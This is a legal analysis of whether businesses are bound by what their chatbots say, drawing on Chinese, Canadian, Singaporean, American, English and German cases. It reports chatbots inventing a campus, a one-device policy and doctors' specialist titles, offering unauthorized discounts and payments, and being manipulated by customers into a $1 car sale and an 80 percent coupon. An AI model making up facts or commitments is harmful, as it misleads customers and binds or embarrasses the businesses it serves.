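Ohio's rule on contracts made by programs comes from § 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and it stops Oak & Son from arguing that no employee saw the conversation. When a human deals with a program, the test is whether the human took an action that they were free to refuse and that they knew, or had reason to know, would lead the program to complete the deal. Clicking "Buy" passes that test. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

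New York is the only state that has not adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 still applies there to interstate and foreign commerce. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

Neither statute settles whether the sofa's buyer gets the 90 days. UETA's section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and E-SIGN's rule on electronic agents applies only if the agent's action is already attributable to the company. UETA's drafters assumed in the late 1990s that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But they added in a comment that autonomous programs might appear during the statute's life, and that courts could then interpret the statute accordingly.

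### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has decided a case in which the promise came from a developer's general-purpose assistant. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, an account for the newspaper People's Court Daily, report that a man surnamed Liang accepted the app's user agreement and registered in March 2025. The app ran on the developer's own language model. On June 29, Liang asked it about a particular university on behalf of a younger sibling who was choosing where to apply.

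Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang called it a liar and wrote that there was no such campus, the app insisted that there was and added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (as translated in Li (2026), *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). It also recommended the Hangzhou Internet Court as a venue. The app admitted the error only when Liang supplied the university's official admissions information.

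Liang took the advice and sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan, about a tenth of what the app had promised. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the promise entitled him to compensation. The developer replied that a model had generated the text, so the text did not express the company's intention. The developer also argued that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing.

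The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. In Chinese law a promise binds only if it is a declaration of intent, meaning an outward expression of someone's will to create a legal effect. According to Song and Wu, the judges gave four reasons why the app's promise was not a declaration by the developer:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the developer's agent or representative, or even the messenger who delivers its declaration.
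- The developer had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying any intention to pay compensation.
- Ordinary social understanding and business practice did not give Liang grounds for reasonable reliance on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the developer had ever indicated to the outside world that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

An American lawyer would recognize most of this reasoning. The judges looked for a manifestation by the principal and a reasonable belief, and found neither. They also considered something like the instrument theory, but rejected it because the chatbot had a different purpose. Only the point about messengers goes further than the Restatement, under which a dog can complete a purchase for its owner. Taken literally, that point would mean no business is bound by anything its chatbot promises, so the scope of the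 ruling depends on how much weight later courts give to the other three points.

The claim about false information failed as well. The judges classed the app as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. They reasoned that such an app has no specific use to test its quality against, that its developer cannot foresee or control its answers well enough, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. The developer had warned of inaccuracy on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had made the app retrieve outside documents to improve accuracy. The judges considered this reasonable care. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, by Seagull Song and Mo Wang (2026), reports that they would demand more of services in fields such as health care and counseling. Liang also offered no evidence of a loss, and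 the judges found that the invented campus had not affected the application. Neither side appealed.

Liang's lawsuit was a poor test case. By the time the app offered him money, he already knew that the campus was invented, and he gave nothing in return for the promise. He does not seem to have done anything because of it, apart from suing. He would probably have lost in California too. A user who had paid for a subscription because the app guaranteed its answers would have given the court a harder question.

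Liang is not the only person to have received such an offer. Sixth Tone reports that an AI system, on behalf of the company that made it, offered a security guard in China a 100,000-yuan contract for the guard's poems and proposed a date for the signing.

### Would a shop's sales chatbot fare differently?

According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, a judge of the Hangzhou court cautioned that the ruling does not cover everything an AI system generates. The judge said the content may still bind the provider in settings such as AI customer service, where users can reasonably rely on the answers. Three of the four reasons are therefore doubtful when applied to Oak & Son. The shop installed Sofia to tell customers about its terms, it invited them to ask, and people commonly rely on what a shop's service desk tells them.

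*AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (Qi, 2026), a People's Daily report, describes a buyer surnamed Gong who was shopping for a used car in a dealer's app in April 2026. The dealer's official chatbot, "Xiaogua," told Gong that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees. After Gong paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. Gong complained and demanded the deposit back. The China Consumers Association reported more such disputes in the first half of 2026. Some businesses had refused to honor their chatbots' statements, saying that an AI's answers "do not represent the company's position."

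An official of the association rejected that excuse, saying that a business's own chatbot cannot bear liability itself but is a tool of the business, and its output is part of the service. The official said that answers from an outside company's general-purpose AI generally do not count as the merchant's promises, so consumers should confirm them with the merchant. The same distinction separates Xiaogua from the app that Liang used.

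Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, sets out a more detailed test in Beijing Daily's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026). Under Li's test, the reply must come from the shop's own official chatbot and must be definite. "Full refund if the goods arrive damaged" can become a term of the sale, but an offer to do one's best to sort things out cannot. Li would then read the reply together with the product page, the order terms, later messages and trade practice. If the reply contains an obvious error that the customer knew or should have known about, the shop does not have to bear full responsibility. This is one court employee's view and is not binding, but it comes close to § 2.03, though it doesn't use the word "authority."

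A new Chinese national standard on customer service supports the same conclusion. It took effect on September 1, 2026, and mostly concerns how customers can get from a chatbot to a human. Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, argues that companies must answer for what their chatbots tell customers, as People's Daily's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) reports. The standard is a recommendation and carries no penalties. But Wu expects regulators and courts to use it as evidence of normal industry practice, according to Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026). If they do, the standard could help a customer show that relying on a chatbot was reasonable.

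In Canada in 2026, a dispute over a chatbot's offer ended without a ruling. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3, which needed expensive repairs, back to the dealership BMW Toronto. The dealership's AI chatbot, Quinn, offered him $27,162.79 by text message, enough to clear what he owed on the car, according to The Autopian. Giacomelli did not know that Quinn was a program, Carscoops reports. He countered with $28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come to the dealership. A salesperson then phoned to tell him that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay $20,000. The dealership honored the original offer after the story reached the news.

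The UCDA, an association of used-car dealers in Ontario, believes there was never a contract. A counteroffer rejects the original offer, and a party can generally withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted. That reasoning is standard on those facts, but it doesn't address Quinn's reply to the counteroffer. If "sounds reasonable" was an acceptance, there was a contract at $28,000, provided Quinn could bind the dealership. The phrase is probably too tentative to be an acceptance, especially with an appointment still to come.

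However, Giacomelli would have had a strong case on authority. The dealership had put Quinn forward to deal with people selling their cars, and he had no warning that Quinn was a program that might make things up. The price was about a third higher than the dealership wanted to pay, but a private seller might take that for a good offer.

### Tricks and obvious mistakes

In December 2023 a customer instructed a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he proposed, then got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a deal. Under § 2.03, the customer could not believe that the dealer had authorized the sale, because his own instruction had produced it. The instrument theory leads to the same result. The owner of Fidelis had to pay because the shopkeeper did not know the dog's trips were unauthorized.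 The shopkeeper could not have claimed payment if he had lured the dog into town himself.

The price alone would probably have been enough to defeat the claim. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a man tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet shown in a television commercial for Pepsi's loyalty program. A federal court in New York rejected his claim because no reasonable person would have taken the commercial for a real offer. Helms and colleagues would extend this reasoning to chatbot offers that are outrageous or plainly against the company's interests. But if a company presents its chatbot as a way of making contracts, they say, a malfunction may not excuse the company unless a customer could see that something was wrong.

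A less extreme case, which Hinojosa retells from an anonymous Reddit post of February 2026, involves a small British business. A customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 percent, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments field. The owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order.

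Under English law, a buyer who must have realized that an offer contained a mistake cannot hold the seller to it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The judge held that the buyer must have realized the error, because the earlier negotiations had been about pieces. A court would have to decide whether the customer with the coupon also realized that the discount was a mistake. An hour of bargaining does not prove it, because people may bargain with shop staff for as long as the staff allow. The rejected code is better evidence, because it showed the customer, before they paid anything, that the shop's own system did not recognize the discount.

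Hinojosa thinks this customer's conduct makes the case easier than most, but she would generally hold businesses to what their chatbots promise. She would also give little weight to standard disclaimers when a business presents the chatbot as its official service channel. Helms and colleagues expect a disclaimer to help the company if customers must acknowledge it before they start, and they recommend stating explicitly that the chatbot cannot bind the company. But they acknowledge that a chatbot saves staff little work if nobody may rely on its answers.

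A discount can be unauthorized without looking like a mistake. People's Daily describes a man who listed a used sound card for 1,000 yuan on a resale platform and agreed to let the platform's AI handle the sale. The AI lowered the price to 400 yuan during haggling. The seller noticed only after a buyer had placed an order, and then closed the order. The 60 percent discount was close to the British one, but a used sound card has no fixed price, and the buyer had no failed coupon code as a warning. The seller had also chosen to let the AI deal with buyers. Under Li's test or § 2.03, this buyer would have a much better claim than the British customer.

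These arguments all depend on what a human customer knew. When programs trade with each other, there may be no human who knows about a deal when it happens. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with that situation in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its systems off from outside price data. B2C2's trading program then sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had entered 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked enough market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

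Quoine argued that the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known it, which would have made the contracts void. The judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made, because the deterministic programs did only what their code required. They asked whether he had known that anyone who accepted such a price would be mistaken, and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

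The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. The programmer in Singapore had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, and the judges could ask him why. Nobody typed 90 days into Sofia, and the engineers who trained the underlying model had never heard of the shop. Mance's question works for either kind of program because it depends only on how the deal would look to a reasonable person. That person would immediately see the mistake if a customer's own AI agent bought a sofa from Sofia for a dollar, but would notice nothing odd about a sofa sold at full price with 90 days to return it.

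## How a company can approve a commitment after the fact

A customer who cannot prove apparent authority may still hold a company to its chatbot's promise if the company later ratified it. Section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines ratification as the affirmance of an earlier act, which then has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. A company can affirm the act in words or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that it consents, so it may ratify a promise without meaning to.

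### What the Restatement requires

In *Ratification*, the law professor Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), traces the rules to two aims that sometimes conflict. Ratification should reflect the principal's consent, and it should be fair to the third party. She compares the power to ratify to an option, because a company that learns of an unauthorized deal can see how prices have moved before it decides whether to take the deal, while the customer waits.

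Because ratification rests on consent, the company must know the material facts (§ 4.06), and its approval must refer to the act in question. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by doing so. The court would not accept this without looking further at the facts, since the paperwork he completed did not indicate that taking the fund's money would mean approving the settlement. By the same reasoning, a shop that sends a disappointed customer a $50 voucher has not agreed to whatever its chatbot promised her.

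Under § 4.05, a company can no longer ratify a commitment if circumstances have changed so much that binding the customer would be unjust, or if she has already made clear that she is withdrawing. In English law, by contrast, ratification is retroactive, so it binds her even if she has already withdrawn. Under § 4.07, the company must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, and if it ratifies, it becomes responsible for what the agent said to win her agreement. A company cannot ratify anything that happened before it existed (§ 4.04).

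The drafters did not have chatbots in mind. Section 4.03 requires someone who "acted or purported to act as an agent," and at common law a program cannot be an agent. A chatbot called Sofia on a shop's website does at least purport to act for the shop. If a judge found that insufficient, the shop's approval might still count as a new promise by the shop, but it would not take effect from the day of the chat.

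### An unauthorized discount, worked through

Suppose that on March 2 a customer asks Sofia for a discount on a $2,000 sofa. Oak & Son has not allowed Sofia to give discounts, but the chatbot offers 25 percent off and sends a payment link for $1,500. The customer pays at once. On March 9 the manager reads the conversation. Assume that Sofia had no apparent authority, because if it did, the shop would already owe the customer the sofa at that price, whatever the manager decided.

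If the manager ships the sofa, the shop has ratified the sale. The contract counts as made on March 2 at $1,500, even if the list price went up on March 5. The manager cannot ship the sofa and bill the customer for the other $500, because ratifying the sale includes accepting the discount. If Sofia also told the customer that the frame was solid oak, the shop is responsible for that statement too.

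DeMott points out that a principal who knowingly accepts similar acts may give the agent actual or apparent authority for the next one. After shipping a dozen orders at Sofia's discounts, Oak & Son would struggle to argue that Sofia had no authority to give them.

If the manager refunds the $1,500 and explains that Sofia had no power to lower the price, the shop has repudiated the sale and keeps the sofa. The shop and the customer can still agree on $1,800, but that would be a new contract. BMW Toronto first disowned its chatbot's offer for a customer's car, then honored it after the publicity, which was probably a new contract of this kind.

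If the manager stays silent, the result depends on how long the silence lasts, and the Restatement does not set a number of days. A few days of silence while the manager checks with the owner would not imply consent. But the shop is holding $1,500 that it received only because of Sofia's offer, and under a comment to § 4.01, a "knowing acceptance of the benefit" ratifies the transaction.

In *GreatAmerica Financial Services Corporation v. Natalya Rodionova Medical Care, P.C.* (2021), Justice Appel wrote for a unanimous Iowa Supreme Court about a much longer delay. A New York doctor's practice had received two copiers and a phone system under a lease of 63 monthly payments of $999. The doctor said her signature on the lease was forged. The practice kept the equipment for seven months and paid seven installments, on invoices that referred to "your agreement." The court held that the practice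 had ratified the lease even if the signature was forged and the doctor had never seen the document. The practice was therefore bound by every term, including one that required payment even if the equipment did not work. Keeping one payment for two or three weeks would be far weaker evidence of ratification, and Appel acknowledged that such disputes often need a trial.

If the warehouse had shipped the sofa automatically on March 4, before anyone had read the chat, that shipment would not ratify the discount, because nobody who could approve it knew about it. From March 9, however, the shop would be keeping the money with full knowledge, and a manager who objected to the price would have to tell the customer reasonably soon.

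An American customer can withdraw while she waits for the shop to decide. According to DeMott, a German customer can demand an answer, and if the shop does not reply within two weeks, the law treats it as having refused. In the United States, by contrast, the shop's silence might eventually bind it.

The manager can also ratify without telling the customer. In American, English and French law, an internal decision can be enough. An email to the warehouse reading "Fine, honor it" could bind Oak & Son even if the manager had a change of mind the next morning, though the customer would have to obtain the email to prove the ratification. German law requires the principal to tell either the agent or the third party.

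Sofia's promise of a 90-day return period is harder to ratify by silence. Say the manager discovers it in March and does nothing about customers who bought in February. They paid the normal price, so the shop has a reason to keep their money apart from the promise. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, quotes a test under which approval can be implied from conduct "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" except approval. Keeping the normal price for a sofa doesn't meet that test. The February customers have a better argument if Sofia concluded the sale as well as describing its terms, because the shop then had to ratify the sale itself. Under § 4.07, it could not do so without also ratifying the promise that persuaded the customer to buy. If the customers used the ordinary checkout, the sale needed no ratification, so they can't make this argument.

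### Logs that nobody reads

Oak & Son stores every conversation Sofia has, but it does not know what is in the transcripts no one has read. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events." Read literally, this means a business could avoid ratifying a commitment by never reading its logs.

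The Restatement is less favorable to the principal. Under a comment to § 4.06, a principal can choose to ratify without knowing the facts. A judge or jury may conclude that the principal did so if it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but went ahead without investigating. In an illustration close to the sofa case, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of a new return policy and better product quality. The principal knows that neither exists but approves the contract anyway, and so takes the risk that its agent misled the customer.

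In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) applied the comment to a case in which a firm had sent illegal text messages advertising loans. Click Media, the marketing company that had hired the firm, knew it might use texts and had required it by contract to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit held that a "commonplace marketing activity" was not a red flag that called for an investigation. Click Media had twice contacted the firm about allegedly unlawful texts, but the court did not count these contacts because they came after the period covered by the lawsuit.

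On this reasoning, knowing that chatbots sometimes invent things probably does not oblige a shop to read all its transcripts, since customer-service chatbots are now as common as marketing texts. Red flags would include a run of orders at prices the shop never set, a customer's email thanking the shop for its 90-day return period, or an automatic summary of the week's chats that listed "90-day returns" as a frequent topic. A manager who had read that summary could not safely claim ignorance of the conversations behind it.

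It is less clear how much investigation is enough. The Commercial Division Blog (2024) reports a New York dispute in which a man called the attorney when he learned of a loan and a forgery. Whether that call was sufficient remained a question of fact.

A manager may also choose to approve terms without reading them, which § 4.06 permits. An example is "We will honor every discount Sofia gave in March." DeMott writes that consent has no effect if it is open-ended or does not specify the conduct, so "We stand by our chatbot" is doubtful as a ratification. If the company says it publicly, though, it could help later customers prove apparent authority.

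### A promise made as the owner

Suppose Sofia tells a hesitant customer, "I own Oak & Son, and I personally guarantee this frame for ten years." The owner reads the message a week later and wants to honor the guarantee. This is difficult because Sofia claimed to be the owner rather than to be acting for her.

Two rules of English law limit a company's ability to ratify a contract, meaning to approve it after the fact. One is that an undisclosed principal, whose existence the third party does not suspect, cannot ratify an unauthorized contract, though it can be bound by an authorized one. This rule comes from *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901). A corn merchant had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and Keighley, Maxsted, up to a certain price. He paid more and bought in his own name. Keighley, Maxsted approved the purchase the next day but later refused the wheat, and the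 seller sued. The House of Lords held that the approval had no effect because the merchant had not told the seller that he was buying for anyone else. Lord Shand contrasted an agency that can be proved with "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor."

The other rule comes from *Brook v. Hook* (1871), in which someone forged Hook's name on a promissory note. Before the note fell due, Hook gave its holder a written statement accepting responsibility for it. According to an Illinois court's summary on cite.case.law, the English court held that even this statement was "inoperative" as a ratification.

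Both rules apply to an assistant that poses as the owner. The owner cannot ratify because the assistant claimed to be her, as Hook's forger claimed to be Hook. If the customer thought she was dealing with the owner personally, the company cannot ratify either, because it was an undisclosed principal, like Keighley, Maxsted.

The owner can still commit herself afterward. When the Court of Appeal ruled on Greenwood's forged checks, Lord Justice Scrutton accepted that a person may adopt a forgery by announcing, "I will recognize this signature as my own." A bank that acts on the announcement can hold him to it. Lord Justice Greer described adoption as making a contract to be bound. On either view, the obligation comes from what the owner did after the fact, so a customer who has only Sofia's message has nothing to enforce.

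American law is more permissive on both points. The third Restatement, unlike the second, allows an undisclosed principal to ratify. DeMott quotes a comment explaining that this is a choice such a principal "should be free to make." The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on commercial transactions, covers forged signatures on checks and notes in § 3-403. According to the official comment (published by the D.C. Council), a forger is not an agent, but the agency rules on ratification still apply. Keeping the benefits of a signature while knowing it was forged can be enough to ratify it. Ratification does not by itself end the victim's claim against the forger, and it does not protect the forger from prosecution.

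Appel extended the idea to the copier lease, reasoning that if an undisclosed principal can ratify, a person can also ratify a forged document. That inference is a little hasty, because an undisclosed principal has somebody secretly acting on its behalf, whereas a forger usually acts for himself. Ikuta read the same Restatement as ruling out ratification when the person who acted neither was an agent nor claimed to be one, and on that ground cleared four companies that had never dealt with the sender of the texts. Sofia has a stronger case for ratification than most people whose signatures are forged, because the chatbot was selling the shop's sofas when it posed as the owner. An American court could plausibly let her ratify the guarantee.

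If Oak & Son is a company, the owner and the company would have to ratify separately. The Commercial Division Blog quotes an earlier New York decision that a man named in personal guaranties of a loan was not personally liable if his signature was forged and he did not know the guaranties existed, even if the loan note had been ratified. A manager who ships the sofa may therefore bind the company to the sale, but not the owner to a personal guarantee she has never heard of. Similarly, if Grok, writing as Musk, promised a user $1,000, xAI's approval would not make Musk personally owe the money.

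### Leaving a post online

Grok's reply about Musk and Epstein contained no promise, so there was no deal to ratify. But an assistant could just as easily make an offer in a public post, and the company might leave the post up.

Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, points out that it is odd for silence to bind a principal, since contract law normally requires a person taking on an obligation to show assent. Under the Restatement, silence can itself show assent. According to a comment quoted in the Texas case *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate*, silence may do so when a reasonable person would object to what others will infer from it.

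Grok answers too many people for anyone to infer much from xAI's failure to correct a particular reply. More can be inferred when the post has been in the news, because staff have presumably seen it and could delete it. The Epstein reply disappeared after almost a day. If it had contained an offer, a day's delay over a holiday weekend would have been poor evidence that xAI approved the offer, and the deletion would have been evidence against approval. A month's delay would be stronger evidence of approval, especially if the company kept using the account to announce its own news.

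Some judges are reluctant to find approval in inaction. According to an opinion published by New Jersey Courts, a jury decided that John Scheffey's "action or lack of action" showed that he intended to ratify his forged signature on a guarantee for a commercial lease. The appeals court vacated the verdict and held that the question should never have reached the jury.

A reader who has acted on the post may not need to prove real approval. Under § 4.08, a company that gives the appearance of having ratified may lose the right to deny it, if someone reasonably relied on the appearance and was worse off as a result. Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement can also make an undisclosed principal liable to such a person if it knew what its agent was doing and took no reasonable steps to warn people. That would suit a reader who believed she was dealing with Musk and did not know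 that xAI's program had written the post, provided a court was willing to treat the program like an agent. (Courts use other tests when the complaint is that a post defames somebody.)

### Cursor and the rule its support bot invented

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, found that switching computers logged them out. When one user emailed customer support, an AI system signing as "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature, but Anysphere had no such rule. Programmers often work on several machines, so the news spread quickly on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some users said they had canceled their subscriptions.

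Within hours the company replied on Reddit that the policy did not exist and that a support bot had given a wrong answer. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologized. He attributed the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure and wrote that the user had received a refund. The company began to label AI-written support emails.

The company repudiated Sam's statement by publicly rejecting it soon after learning of it and telling users that they could go on using several machines. The refund did not amount to approval of the statement. As with the $25,000 in *Siener*, a payment is approval only if it refers to the act in question, and refunding the customer did not enforce the one-device rule.

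The logouts could have made the case harder to decide, because until the company denied the rule, its software behaved much as though the rule were real. If staff had read Sam's emails and corrected neither the emails nor the logouts for weeks, users could reasonably have concluded that the company approved of the rule.

Even then, ratification would have gained Anysphere very little. Ratifying a bot's statement gives it the force of an authorized one, but an authorized employee could not have taken multi-device use away from people who had already paid for it, unless their contracts allowed the change. Sam's email also offered customers nothing they would want to enforce. Those who canceled because of it could complain only that a false statement had caused them a loss.

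## False information from a company's chatbot

The Cursor users who canceled over a nonexistent rule had no promise to enforce, but a company can also be liable for giving false information. In the two leading rulings, a traveler in Canada won compensation from an airline, and a consumer association in Germany won an order against a company that sells beauty treatments.

### The Air Canada chat

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued," according to a screenshot Moffatt gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

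The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of Air Canada's site, where the policy instead excluded requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned from an employee that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterward. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

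Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but pointed to the link. The employee added that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. (When Moffatt applied, the flight home was still a day away, so the trip was arguably not complete even under the rule on the linked page. The tribunal did not discuss this.)

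Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the program that produced the reply. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so someone at the airline may have written the reply as part of a script. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat a hallucination.

### How the tribunal reached its decision

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case based on the documents. Moffatt said they had relied on the chatbot, and Rivers treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had never mentioned it.

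In the best-known passage of the decision, Rivers wrote that Air Canada "in effect" suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," and he called this "a remarkable submission." The phrase about a separate entity is his own description. As he reports it, the airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot, and had not explained why. Taken literally, that argument would also excuse Air Canada for what its human staff tell passengers, although employers are generally liable for careless statements their staff make at work.

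Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. This reasoning is close to the instrument theory, under which the words in Oak & Son's chat window are the shop's own. Because he reasoned this way, he did not have to ask whether a program can be an agent.

He then found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. That duty required it to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading.

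Rivers found that the airline had not taken such care, but his reasons are brief. He said Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. These points help explain why Moffatt could trust the chatbot, but they have little to do with how carefully the airline had built or tested it. Air Canada gave Rivers no evidence about that. If a company produced its test records, the tribunal would have to decide whether a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the company has taken reasonable care, as the Hangzhou court thought it could.

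Rivers also accepted that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not. The link was the airline's best argument, because the correct rule was one click away. Rivers did not record whether Moffatt had opened the page. A customer who had read both versions would have known that they conflicted, and would have found it harder to justify buying without asking the airline which was right.

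On loss, Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into reduced fares before booking and had kept asking for the refund afterward.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but it did not supply the relevant text. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved any defense based on the contract. He did not rule out such a defense, so a company that has a clear disclaimer in its terms and submits those terms as evidence might do better.

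### What Moffatt won

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. To work out the damages, he took C$380 as the basic fare each way, added taxes and charges, and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid.

The figures contain two C$10 errors. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto was C$464.23 with taxes and charges, not C$474.23. With both corrected, the damages should have been C$670.88.

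Rivers's measure of the loss matters more. To undo the effect of the false statement, he took the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the market value, and treated the bereavement fare as the market value. That was generous, because a bereavement fare is a discount and most passengers presumably paid more. Moffatt received roughly as much as if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise. The result is defensible because a correct answer might have led Moffatt to apply before flying, while the reduced fare was still available, but Rivers did not give that reason.

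The tribunal's measure of loss may not help other customers. The Oak & Son buyer who relied on Sofia's 90 days paid, say, $2,000 for a sofa that was worth $2,000 at the time. By that measure she has lost nothing, although she is stuck with a sofa she does not want. She could ask a judge to consider what she would have done if Sofia had correctly told her 30 days, but she would then have to prove that she would have bought nothing or bought elsewhere. She would not have to prove this if she could show that the 90 days were part of her contract.

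Rivers did not decide whether Moffatt had a contract on the chatbot's terms or whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer them. His decision also does not bind any court. Moffatt could file the order with British Columbia's Provincial Court and enforce it like one of that court's own orders, but filing it would only help with collecting the money.

### Three questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

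The German case involved a chatbot's statements about people. Aesthetify GmbH, a company in Recklinghausen, offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors also work there as doctors and appear in a reality show as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed officially recognized training in a field and passed an examination.

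On April 3, 2025, a user asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website three questions about the two men. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in "aesthetic treatments." Germany has no specialist title in aesthetic medicine or aesthetic treatments. Each reply ended with an offer to book an appointment. This account comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of May 12, 2026 (4 UKl 3/25), published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case.

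Aesthetify said that an outside contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only material such as Aesthetify's own web pages and lists of common questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company as specialists, so the model may have taken a true statement about them and applied it to the directors. The judges did not establish what caused the error, and their reasoning did not require them to.

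The association sent a warning letter on April 10. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had a line added to the prompt instructing the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt," and a filter added to remove that word from the replies. On April 23 the company admitted a "regrettable technical oversight." But it did not pay the €260 that the association charged for the letter or sign an undertaking that would have made it liable to a penalty if the false statements recurred, and the association sued.

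The company was the defendant, and the court made its order against it alone. DLA Piper wrongly writes that the court held the two doctors responsible for what the chatbot says. OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, contains the same error. The penalties may have caused the confusion. Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of the order, and the court can also impose detention of up to six months, which the managing directors would have to serve.

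### Why the replies were the company's own conduct

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts that are likely to lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise make. A commercial act must be someone's conduct. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's replies were not anyone's conduct, because the program calculated them from statistical probabilities and no human had decided their content.

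The judges disagreed, reasoning that people can also act through technical means. They relied on a 2021 ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof about a website that automatically generated contracts from its customers' answers. That court had treated generating a contract as an act of the company behind the website, although no employee was involved in the individual case. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract generator might differ from the chatbot because it assembled passages that people had written in advance. They considered this unimportant because both programs handled each request without human help and each company had chosen to put its program online in that form. The contractor's involvement did not help Aesthetify, which was responsible under the Act for the people it had hired to do the work.

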